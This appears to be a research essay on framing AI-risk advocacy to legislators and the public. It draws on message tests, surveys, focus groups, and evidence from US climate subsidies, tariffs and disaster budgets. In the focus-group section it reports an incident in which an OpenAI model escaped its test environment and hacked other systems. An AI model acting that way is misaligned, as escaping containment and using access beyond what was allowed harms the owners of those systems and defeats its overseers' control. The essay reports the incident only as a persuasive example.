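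Cosponsorship is stronger evidence, because the legislator's name goes on the public record. But it is still a form of Mayhew's position taking, and it carries little political risk when the bill helps veterans and nobody powerful objects. Zelizer chose subjects with broad bipartisan support to avoid doing harm by influencing real legislation. Some bills in the later experiment did have opponents, such as one on paid leave for Veterans Day that business groups resisted. But neither experiment involved an industry that saw a bill as a threat to its main product, which is how some AI companies may see compulsory testing.

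Votes on laws depend on many things that a message does not change, including party leaders, the other contents of the bill and the deals that members have already made. A message could shift a member's private opinion without changing the vote. It could also change only the vote, as the New Mexico legislators could vote with their districts without changing their minds about the budget. So a 30% rise in engagement does not imply any particular rise in votes.

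None of these experiments compares a local frame for AI risk with a direct statement of the risk. Advocacy groups report how many legislators supported them after a briefing, but without a control group these counts cannot show how much of that support came from the briefing. A proper test would randomly assign legislators to three groups. One would be briefed on the amendment's value to local employers and hospitals, another on loss of control and extinction, and the third would not be briefed. The same person would have to give both briefings, because the choice between a staffer and an advocate could easily affect legislators more than the choice of argument.

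Such a test is difficult because the sample may be too small. Emails can reach all 7,300 state legislators, but a chamber voting on AI testing may have only a hundred members. Zelizer addressed this problem by using 16 bills, which gave him over 1,200 combinations of legislator and bill to compare. A similar test on AI policy would need several comparable bills in the same session, or the same bill in several states.

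The researchers would also have to decide what counts as success. If they counted support for any AI bill, the local frame could appear to succeed when legislators had only backed substitutes, such as retraining grants, instead of bills on long-term risk. The researchers would need to offer each legislator both kinds of bill and record which one the legislator supported.

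## Tests of AI risk messages on the public

The House member deciding on the testing amendment will pay some attention to what constituents think of it. Their views reach the member through polls, letters, calls and elections. An advocate who cannot persuade the member directly can try to persuade constituents, and must again choose whether to present the long-term risk as a local, near-term concern or state it outright.

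People can tell a pollster that they worry about AI, or that they favour a rule, without any effort, but someone has to be willing to write a letter to a legislator. An election puts pressure on a legislator only if the issue is salient, meaning that it matters enough to voters, compared with other issues, to affect their choice. Tests of messages therefore measure three main outcomes: concern about a harm, support for a policy, and willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition.

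A message can change people's attitudes without changing their behaviour, and vice versa. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with more than 14,000 people, in which persuasion by AI systems raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. There was no evidence that the effects on attitudes matched the effects on behaviour. The experiments did not test warnings about AI, but they give reason to doubt that a more worried public will automatically write more letters.

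### How worried people are

Most people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, ran the survey. It found that 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Citing this survey and earlier British government polling, the paper also puts concern about loss of control at around 60%, about the same as concern about jobs.

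According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), however, Seismic found that the public ranks existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) last among possible concerns about AI. The two findings are compatible, because someone can worry about five things and still rank one of them last. People can also imagine losing control of an AI system without imagining that everyone dies.

People in the five-country survey also considered AI as a whole a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for a climate coalition, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance to Americans in March 2026, although it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. A legislator might therefore see a poll in which most of the district worries about AI and correctly conclude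 that few people will base their vote on it.

The evidence conflicts on whether concern about loss of control is falling, though some advocates believe it is collapsing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Seismic for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, described concern as "holding steady" in November 2025. Seismic did its five-country fieldwork in a single month, so a two-year fall would have to come from a comparison with another survey. A change of wording can easily produce a gap of thirty points, for example if one survey asks whether people are concerned at all and the other asks them to pick their main concerns. The two figures show a trend only if both surveys asked the same question of similar people.

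Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments on how warnings of catastrophe affect people's concerns about AI. The 10,800 participants, in the US and the UK, read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe did.

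This answers the common objection that talking directly about extinction distracts people from harms already under way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction but still describes the result as welcome. But the experiments measured people's concern after they had read some headlines. They don't show whether the extra concern lasts or would lead anyone to write to a legislator.

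### Support for rules

Support for regulation is broad and seems to depend little on which danger people have in mind. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly in their aim (innovation or safety), who was in charge (government or technology companies), and scope (national or international). These features varied independently, so Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

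Participants chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%. The other two features had about a quarter as much effect on their choices. The preference for safety was similar whether the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. It was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, but left-right ideology made no difference.

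People with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. Many legislators come from this group and mix with others like them, so they may underestimate how much their constituents want safety.

People give up nothing by supporting a hypothetical proposal, and they may be less keen on safety when it requires a sacrifice. An October 2025 Gallup poll, cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, did include a tradeoff, and 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Slower development is still easier to accept than the loss of a local employer.

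A local grievance about AI can grow without increasing general support for regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Opposition to a nearby data centre had risen by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. That share was already high, which left less room for an increase, and four months is a short time. Still, if anger about data centres were turning into demand for AI regulation, that share should have risen somewhat by then.

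*UK Compass*, a study based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that 85% wanted stronger AI laws and that those who favoured regulation were more likely to vote. Age and education could explain this link, since older and better-educated people vote more and, according to Lundgren and Tallberg, also support AI regulation more. Supporters might also turn out in large numbers but vote entirely on other issues.

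### Which harms move people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure action as well as opinion. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money, it describes a "mobilization gap" in which majorities are concerned about AI and favour regulation, but few people take part in campaigns. It planned to present different AI harms to different groups of people, then record what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

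*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports on a randomised, preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored highest, at 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

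The index probably measures each harm against the strongest one, since the top score is exactly 100. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people acted. Its meaning also depends on what zero stands for, which the essay does not explain. Zero could mean that nobody acts, or it could mean the level of action among people who have read about no harm.

The difference is large. Suppose the index reflected only petition signatures and the trial included only these four harms. The percentages below are invented, but both columns fit the published scores, and in both, just over a quarter of people sign overall.

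| Harm | Score | Share signing if zero means nobody signs | Share signing if zero means 20% sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 | 48% | 30% |
| Job loss | 58 | 28% | 26% |
| Harm to relationships | 38 | 18% | 24% |
| Human extinction | 14 | 7% | 21% |

An advocate who chose extinction over the environment would lose six of every seven signatures in the first case and fewer than three in ten in the second. The actual index may also include people's stated intentions, as the proposal planned, which would further weaken its link to signatures. The ranking of the harms is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps between them.

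Chance could also affect the order. The proposal planned eight groups. If the trial kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect a difference in signing of about eight percentage points between two groups. Extinction would then be clearly behind job loss in the first case, but in the second the difference could easily be due to chance.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on an AI protest in London, mentions research by Social Change Lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. An advocate who chose a message by people's willingness to act, rather than by how much it frightened them, would pick the environment instead.

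According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the trial linked action to anger, present harm, and concern for other people. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People who already distrust AI companies may be both angrier and readier to sign, so this does not show that making people angrier would produce more signatures. Extinction would harm other people, so its low score more likely comes from its distance in time or from doubt that it will happen.

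The essay also cites two real campaigns as evidence. About 300 people came to the largest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of frontier models, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes far less time than attending a march. The march was also about much more than extinction. Transformer reports that PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group with broader aims, and that protesters often brought up data centres and water use.

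### Which messages people find compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues compared AI risk messages in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high mark.

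Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues present this as evidence of what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody in the survey had to do either. The test measured how appealing each message was, which may differ from its effect on concern, policy support or action.

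The scores are also relative. A theme scores about zero when people pick its messages as the best and the worst equally often, and something has to come last even if every message works. If five messages each persuaded 12% of readers to contact a legislator and a sixth persuaded 10%, the sixth would probably come last but would still be worth using. Only a comparison with people who saw no message could show whether the messages about existential risk had any effect.

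The paper's opening summary describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction came third overall, ahead of inequality and mental health, two harms that people can already see around them. It did particularly well among Trump voters and the oldest participants. If the member's district is older and conservative, an advocate might do better describing a mass attack directly than using some of the local substitutes.

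Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can change a theme's position. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Different wording might similarly have raised or lowered the average for the existential risk theme.

### Why extinction messages might fail

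Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to messages about extinction. The first is that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing the message and holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so they do not realize how quickly AI could advance once it helps to improve itself. The third is that people engage less with information they cannot relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

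Other researchers have tested all three ideas on other subjects, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. Existential risk scored badly in their message test, as the barriers would predict, but many other explanations would predict the same result. For example, participants may have thought extinction unlikely.

The first barrier is hard to reconcile with some of the results. Messages about children did well, although people in the focus groups connected that subject with teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. So did messages about weapons of mass destruction, which involve death on a vast scale. An attack with such weapons threatens the reader too, so the success of those messages is hard to explain by saying that people fear their own death more than a stranger's. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments,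 people who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, although under the theory at least some of them should have pushed the thought away.

None of these studies tested the second barrier. A test would require showing people the same risk with and without an explanation of how quickly AI is improving. The third barrier fits the evidence best. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that raised public concern. They note that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is why the film worked, people can face the idea of mass death when they have seen something like it before.

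*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes a different third barrier to the paper, which is that people feel powerless because extinction leaves no victim to rescue and no community to protect. This is also plausible and equally untested, but it leads to different advice. If the problem is a lack of precedent, an advocate should look for a real example, whereas if it is powerlessness, the advocate should give people something they can do, such as asking the member to vote for the testing amendment.

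### When a warning becomes believable

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which the research firm Engagious tested messages on AI risk. The rounds took place on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The firm recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which parts of a script they like.

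The first script used warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to justify concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

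The firm had expected to earn trust by starting with present-day worries and then introduce catastrophic risk. In the first round, however, conservatives heard about jobs, children and privacy but did not believe in the larger danger until they heard of a real event that resembled it. An advocate who talks to the member about the car-parts plant and hopes to move on later to loss of control could have the same difficulty.

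Participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One was for the Department of Energy to test AI systems for risks, much as the amendment would have a government office do. The other five were compulsory incident reports, a way to switch AI off in a crisis, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to legislate if Congress does not, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they were more receptive to these specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

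This is a small qualitative study, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the dial scores. If both rounds had one group of ten for each of the four kinds of participant, there would have been eighty people in total. One forceful speaker can influence everyone else in a group that small. Such groups can show how people reason about a message, but not what share of the country's conservatives it would persuade.

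Comparing the rounds is also less reliable than running a randomised experiment. The second script dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people stupider, replaced it with the argument that AI is dehumanising, and added an open admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Both scripts also covered present harms before future ones, so the study did not test whether the incident would have been as persuasive on its own. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to hear about the incident alone, the present harms alone, or both.

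### Why the rankings differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different harms. The environment came first in Social Change Lab's British trial but was not one of the six themes in the American message test. The American test had a separate theme for children, while the British trial's relationship harms were not specifically about children. Each study compared only the messages on its own list, so a different list could have produced a different winner.

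Messages about jobs did better in the American test than in the British trial, perhaps because people can find a message compelling without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Someone like that could pick a message about jobs as the most compelling of four and still not sign a petition. Another possible explanation, suggested by Trippenbach and colleagues, is that inflation and living costs made Americans particularly responsive to messages about work.

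News also affects the results. In the British trial, people's written answers showed more anger about children's safety during the peak week of a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Engagious found conservatives hard to persuade in July and much easier to persuade in August. A ranking of AI harms can therefore go out of date within weeks, so an advocate should check when a test took place before relying on it.

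All of these tests measure people's average response, but the people who write to legislators are not average. A House district has about 760,000 residents, so 500 letters about the testing amendment would come from fewer than one in 1,500 of them. A warning of extinction that does not move most readers could still produce more letters than a message about jobs if it persuades a few people to care intensely. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that such warnings moved people who already work on AI safety, and they regard those people as unusual. A survey of a thousand Americans would include, on average, less than one person from a group as rare as the letter writers, so researchers can learn very little from it about what would make them write.

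## Local jobs and climate votes in Congress

In the message tests, people judged sentences about jobs, and in the climate webinar experiment, local officials read one and decided whether to click. No actual jobs depended on their responses. US climate policy is a much stronger test of the local frame, because from 2022 the federal government subsidised factories and solar farms in the districts of many legislators who opposed the policy. If a local economic stake can win a legislator's vote on a long-term risk, it should have done so in this case.

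The subsidies came from the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history, which President Joe Biden signed in August 2022. It works mainly through tax credits, so a company that builds a solar farm or makes batteries in the US pays less tax. No Republican in Congress voted for it. In July 2025 a Republican Congress passed a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that ended the credits for wind and solar power years early.

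### Why local jobs might protect a climate law

The Act's designers expected the people who benefited from its subsidies to defend them. When a tax credit leads a company to build a plant, the owners, workers and local suppliers stand to lose income if the credit ends. When a later Congress considers repeal, they press their representative to vote against it, whatever that representative thinks about climate change. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls such groups "winning coalitions". The approach also fits Arnold's account of what members of Congress like, because the benefits went to particular places while taxpayers everywhere shared the cost.

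Most of the gains were expected to go to Republican districts. CSIS puts their share at 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs. Inside Climate News' *Mayors Across US Urge Congress Not to Repeal Clean Energy Tax Credits* reports that local leaders who petitioned Congress to keep the credits gave the same share of investment but only 53% of the jobs. Such counts depend on what companies choose to announce. The climate news organisation Floodlight reports that about a third of the data in one widely used tally lacked either a dollar amount or a number of jobs. According to Semafor, another database put the Republican share at 77% of the $289 billion companies had invested by the end of 2024.

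Republicans held about half the seats in the House, so by every count their districts received far more than a proportional share of the money. Their share of the jobs, which voters notice more easily than capital spending, is less certain. If it was closer to 53%, it was only slightly more than proportional.

### Thirty-two possible holdouts

*Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025), a University of Oxford study, scored House Republicans on the private clean energy investment announced in their districts, the competitiveness of their seats, and their environmental voting records. It named 32 who might vote against a large-scale repeal, 14 of whom had signed a letter in August 2024 asking the Speaker to keep the credits. The Republican majority was three seats or fewer, so a handful of holdouts could have stopped the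 bill.

The forecast's own figures gave a reason to doubt it. Of the 25 Republican districts with the most investment, 23 were solidly Republican, and only four of the 25 members were among the 32. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, whose district had the most investment at $12.8 billion, was not on the list. A member from a solidly Republican district has little to fear from a Democrat in November but can lose a primary to another Republican. Jacobs's argument that safe legislators are freer to invest in the future depends on the danger coming from voters who dislike the costs, but here it came from the members' own party.

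In March 2025, 21 House Republicans defended the credits in a letter to the chair of the committee that writes tax law. Their districts had attracted billions of dollars in new investment, and they warned that they might oppose the budget bill (Siegel and Bikales, 2025, *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits*). Fourteen of them repeated their support in May, a week before the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. One of the fourteen, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but had intended to support the bill, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. The other 20 signers of the March letter all voted for it, according to the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups. Any one of them could have defeated the bill by voting no.

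The House approved the final version in July by 218 to 214. The only Republicans who voted against it were Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Massie of Kentucky, according to the trade publication pv magazine, and the Clerk of the House recorded no absences. So 31 of the 32 possible holdouts voted for the law, all except Fitzpatrick. He had the best environmental voting record of any House Republican but, in Mihan and Fankhauser's data, no clean energy investment in his district.

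Buddy Carter of Georgia had signed both letters, and his district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs linked to the Act. He voted for the bill in May, saying it would deliver Trump's whole domestic agenda. The bill also cut taxes, changed Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and paid for border security, so a member could not save the credits without voting against all of it. Mihan and Fankhauser had warned that pressure from party leaders might lead even the letter's signers to vote yes.

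The final vote still provides little evidence of whether investment changed members' opinions, because 218 of 220 Republicans voted the same way. Any effect investment had was too weak to overcome the pressure to pass the bill.

### What members won in drafting

Members who never intended to defeat the bill could still try to change it. Inside Climate News reports that House leaders eased some of the signers' concerns by keeping biofuel tax credits in the draft. The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy* reports that Don Bacon of Nebraska, one of the 21, later cited the nuclear power and biofuel provisions as gains. Both industries had Republican allies long before 2022, so their success is weak evidence that the Act's new plants created new defenders.

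The holdouts did worse on wind and solar. Thirteen House Republicans asked for the tax credits to be phased out more slowly and for companies to keep the right to sell them to other firms, according to S&P Global. House leaders instead sped up the phase-out to satisfy members who wanted deeper spending cuts. The Senate then relaxed some terms, and the final law preserved the right to sell credits and gave wind and solar developers a year to start building, compared with sixty days in the House bill. The House members had urged the Senate to soften the bill, but senators had their own reasons to do so, and it is hard to say how much the requests mattered.

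Some evidence suggests that local investment was associated with a softer position on repeal. David Spence, a professor at the University of Texas, examined the districts of 38 House Republicans who had signed a letter demanding full repeal and found that only ten had projects funded through the Act. However, 28 of the 38 districts leaned at least ten points more Republican than the country, so the members' position may have had more to do with their voters than with a lack of local projects. Ralph Norman of South Carolina demanded full repeal even though his district had six projects with commitments for 1,933 jobs. Some of his constituents objected to one of them, a solar panel factory, because of the chemicals it would use.

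No published study appears to have isolated the effect of district investment on what members asked for during drafting. Researchers would need to compare members with similar voters but different amounts of investment, and trace each concession to the people who requested it. Research since the repeal has mostly examined voters, and it helps explain why members felt so little pressure from home.

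### Who got the credit for the factories

*Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) draws on three national surveys from 2024 with more than 5,000 respondents. People who lived closer to a project subsidised by Biden's policies were more likely to know about it, whatever their party, but no more likely to credit him. Among all respondents, 49% thought their governor was at least partly responsible and 41% gave Biden some credit, according to DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*.

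The researchers also collected public statements about more than 300 projects. Companies commented on nearly every project, and governors spoke more often than other elected officials. Both credited state and local figures more often than the Biden administration. In Arnold's terms, voters saw the effect but heard little that would help them trace it to a vote in Congress.

Biden may have had a reason to stay in the background. In an interview with the climate news site Heatmap, Gazmararian discussed a trade-off between taking credit for a policy and making it last. If a Democratic president put his name on a battery plant in a Republican district, it might win him some votes, but the local Republican would find it harder to defend. Similarly, if one party claimed credit for AI testing, members of the other could find it harder to defend.

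The political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd examined two battery plants sponsored by Ford in *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, published by the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. The Michigan plant was expected to create 1,700 jobs, and the Kentucky plant 5,000, or one for every 22 people in its county. Local leaders welcomed the jobs but mostly believed that the plants would go ahead without federal help. The researchers found only one instance of a federal legislator linking either plant to federal support, a tweet by a Democratic senator from Michigan. The Republicans who represented the areas criticised federal policy on electric vehicles.

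Many of the people who would benefit were not there yet, because a plant that has not opened has no production workers to write letters or attend meetings. Construction workers arrived sooner, and union members turned out to support the Michigan plant, but there were few of them in a farming area. Opponents already lived nearby. In Marshall Township, three challengers campaigned against local officials who had supported the plant, and all three won.

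None of this produced a clear reward at the polls. Bergquist and Shepherd found no gain for the Democratic presidential candidate in counties with new clean energy factories. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared counties that received investment because of the Act with similar counties that did not, and found no consistent reward or punishment across the 2024 presidential, congressional and gubernatorial elections. Earlier studies had found that voters punish governments for major climate reforms, so the subsidies may have spared Democrats a backlash.

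Supporters and critics of the strategy draw different conclusions from the repeal. Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* calls it the "nail in the coffin" for the political theory behind the Act. Kupzok (2025), in *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions*, argues that an alliance of environmentalists and industries that can profit from cutting emissions is still the most promising way to sustain climate policy. The 2025 votes are evidence against the claim that such an alliance can protect a law from a determined majority within three years of its passage. They don't show that another strategy, such as a carbon tax, would have passed or lasted longer.

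### How many jobs the subsidies brought

The theory also assumes that subsidies bring enough jobs for voters to notice. In the World Bank working paper *Is Place-Based Green Industrial Policy Effective?*, Keuzenkamp, Mazza and colleagues (2026) tested this for one part of the Act. The government paid a bonus for wind and solar projects in "energy communities", mainly places with a history of coal, oil or gas work. For developers who claimed a credit based on construction costs, the bonus raised it from 30% to 40% of those costs. The researchers compared energy communities with other places before and after the Act, through 2024.

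The bonus raised the chance that a census tract, an area with about 4,000 residents, would gain a solar investment in a given quarter from about 1 in 1,000 to 2.4 in 1,000. That is 0.14 percentage points, or 144%, higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The bonus did not affect wind investment.

The bonus had little detectable effect on jobs. The share of job advertisements that mentioned solar energy rose by 0.033 percentage points, from roughly 11 in every 10,000 to nearly 15, but this increase could be due to chance (p < 0.10). Total employment showed no detectable change, and neither did the Republican share of the presidential vote in the Midwestern states where the researchers could make a fair comparison. The researchers roughly estimate that the bonus cost about $276,000 for each additional vacancy, or $1.1 million including the ordinary tax credit.

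Solar farms cost a lot to build but need few people to run them, and the construction work is temporary. The paper cites an estimate that $1 million of spending supports 7.5 full-time jobs in solar energy, compared with 16.5 in durable goods manufacturing. The result therefore applies to power generation and provides little evidence about battery factories like the ones in Michigan and Kentucky.

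The bonus performed well as climate policy. Keuzenkamp and colleagues estimate that it cost the government $5 to $11 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, or $21 to $42 with the ordinary credit included, which is cheaper than US subsidies for electric cars. A policy can thus make good progress on a long-term risk and still disappoint people who were told to expect jobs. If advocates promoted it as a source of jobs, opponents can fairly judge it by how many it creates. Factories can disappoint in the same way. Michigan's governor faced criticism for claiming credit in advance for jobs that fell short of projections, and in December 2025 Ford announced large layoffs at the Kentucky battery plant.

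### When solar factories did change votes

Local industry apparently changed votes in 2023 on the narrower question of solar panel tariffs. The Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese companies were sending panels through Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam to avoid US tariffs. In June 2022 Biden suspended any new tariffs on panels from those countries for two years so that American developers could keep building. In April 2023 the House voted 221 to 202 to end the suspension. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Friday, April 28th, 2023* (2023) records that 12 Democrats voted for the measure and 8 Republicans voted against it.

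Most solar manufacturers stood to gain from tariffs because they compete with imported panels, while developers and installers stood to lose because they buy them. In an analysis for CSIS, Nathan Mariano found that each solar factory in a district more than doubled the likelihood that a Democrat would support the tariffs. The number of solar developers in a district had no significant connection with the vote.

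If a Democrat with no solar factory in the district had a 4% chance of voting against Biden, and each factory doubled that chance, a member with one factory would have an 8% chance and a member with two would have a 16% chance. Most Democrats with a factory would still have voted with Biden. The estimate is also based on only 12 defections, and factories are more common in industrial districts, where members may have other reasons to favour tariffs.

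Yet the measure would have failed by 209 to 214 if those 12 Democrats had stayed with their party and nobody else had changed sides. One of them, Marcy Kaptur of Ohio, explained her vote in her office's *Kaptur Votes To Disapprove Biden Decision Suspending Solar Tariffs* (2023), saying that new energy technology must not come at the expense of thousands of workers at two local manufacturers, First Solar and Toledo Solar.

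Defecting was easier than on the budget law, partly because members were voting on tariffs alone. The solar industry was divided and fossil fuel companies had no clear position, so a member's vote did not show whether they were for or against clean energy. A Democrat could also present a vote for tariffs as a stand against China. And Biden had promised a veto, so members could please a local company without expecting the tariffs to return, which made the vote closer to what Mayhew calls position taking.

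The Oregon television station KOIN lists the eight Republicans who defected, including Garbarino, Nick LaLota, Mike Lawler and Mariannette Miller-Meeks. These four also signed the March 2025 letter defending the clean energy credits, yet all four voted for the final budget law that cut those credits. They represented the same states as before and still said they cared about local energy investment. But in 2023 they could act on that concern without blocking their party's whole programme.

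The tariff vote also shows that local interests can work against the long-term aim. Tariffs make imported panels more expensive, which can slow the construction of solar farms. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), the threat of tariffs had already delayed or cancelled hundreds of solar projects. Kaptur's side could reply that the US needs its own manufacturers to rely on solar power for decades. But a factory owner wants protection from competitors whether or not it reduces emissions. An advocate who brings local companies into a debate cannot assume that those companies will support the measure that best reduces the risk.

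### Hot weather and climate bills

Climate change also affects the weather in a legislator's district, which raises the question of whether direct experience of a harm influences legislators more than the promise of a benefit. In *Hot Districts, Cool Legislation*, Bromley-Trujillo and Holman (2021) compared unusual temperatures in state legislators' districts with the climate bills those legislators sponsored. The study covered 25,000 legislators from 2011 to 2015, but that figure probably counts many people more than once, since there are only about 7,400 state legislative seats.

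One study linked unusual local temperatures to climate bill sponsorship among Democrats but not among Republicans. Because legislators do not control the weather, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of districts with and without factories. But the study did not measure votes.

As with Zelizer's briefings, the response came mainly from legislators who were already sympathetic. A local event seems to give them a reason to act now, while members whose party rejects the wider problem can treat the event as ordinary bad weather. If AI becomes as partisan as climate change, a cyberattack on a local hospital could prompt bills from only one party. Before then, the same attack might persuade members of both parties to act.

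### What carries over to AI testing

The House member's testing amendment would be easier to defend with local arguments than the clean energy credits were in 2025, as long as it gets a separate vote, because the member could support it without opposing a president's whole programme. That advantage disappears if negotiators drop the amendment from the final spending bill, because the member must then vote for the bill without it or against the whole bill. Advocates would do better to appeal to a member's local concerns while the bill is still being drafted, when a request carries little risk for the member. The record of 2025 suggests that a letter of support is poor evidence of how its signers will vote once party leaders want the bill passed.

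A divided industry could also help. Developers of frontier models would pay for testing, but the companies that buy their systems might want it. If the car-parts plant plans to run its machines with AI, its managers have a reason to ask for independently tested models. CSIS notes that a split among oil and gas companies over methane rules in 2021 led some Republicans to vote with Democrats or abstain. A similar split over AI would let a member support testing and still claim to side with business. The split would be less useful if each group merely wanted rules that burdened its rivals, as happened with the tariffs.

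The hardest condition for AI safety to meet is having organised beneficiaries. The clean energy credits paid for plants with owners and workers who could defend them. AI safety mostly prevents harm, so few of the people it protects would know they had anything to defend. A testing laboratory's staff would defend its budget, but they would have reason to do so even if the tests were useless. Data-centre workers may see testing as a threat because their jobs depend on building more AI.

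Some organisations, such as hospitals and electricity companies, already have an interest in part of the problem because they face cyberattacks. They also employ many voters and have trade associations that follow legislation. They could plausibly support tests of whether a new model helps attackers. They have much less reason to lobby for tests for loss of control, which would protect their patients and customers no more than anyone else.

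## Pandemic and disaster preparedness budgets

Governments pay to prevent floods and epidemics, even though few of the people they protect know it, and their budgets record how much they spent, when and where. Procurement and security, two of the usual ways to present AI risk as a local, near-term concern, also have a long history in preparedness funding. The US government has paid for vaccine plants in particular towns and has sent counter-terrorism money to every state.

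### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra found that US voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. They compared the vote in about 3,100 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county over the previous three years. Relief was money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness was money spent beforehand, for example on flood control or earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so a permanent feature such as a hurricane-prone coast could not produce the result, and they also allowed for national swings in the vote.

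When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the party's vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

Disaster relief earned votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared purposes such as clearing debris. This fits Mayhew's account of particularized benefits, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to win support with a local project. A flood wall or an AI testing laboratory would be local, but nobody would receive a personal share of it. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went directly to individuals, because only 0.4%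 of it did.

Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, so delay does not seem to explain the result. But this test covers only the timing of the work, and the flood that a project protects against may come much later.

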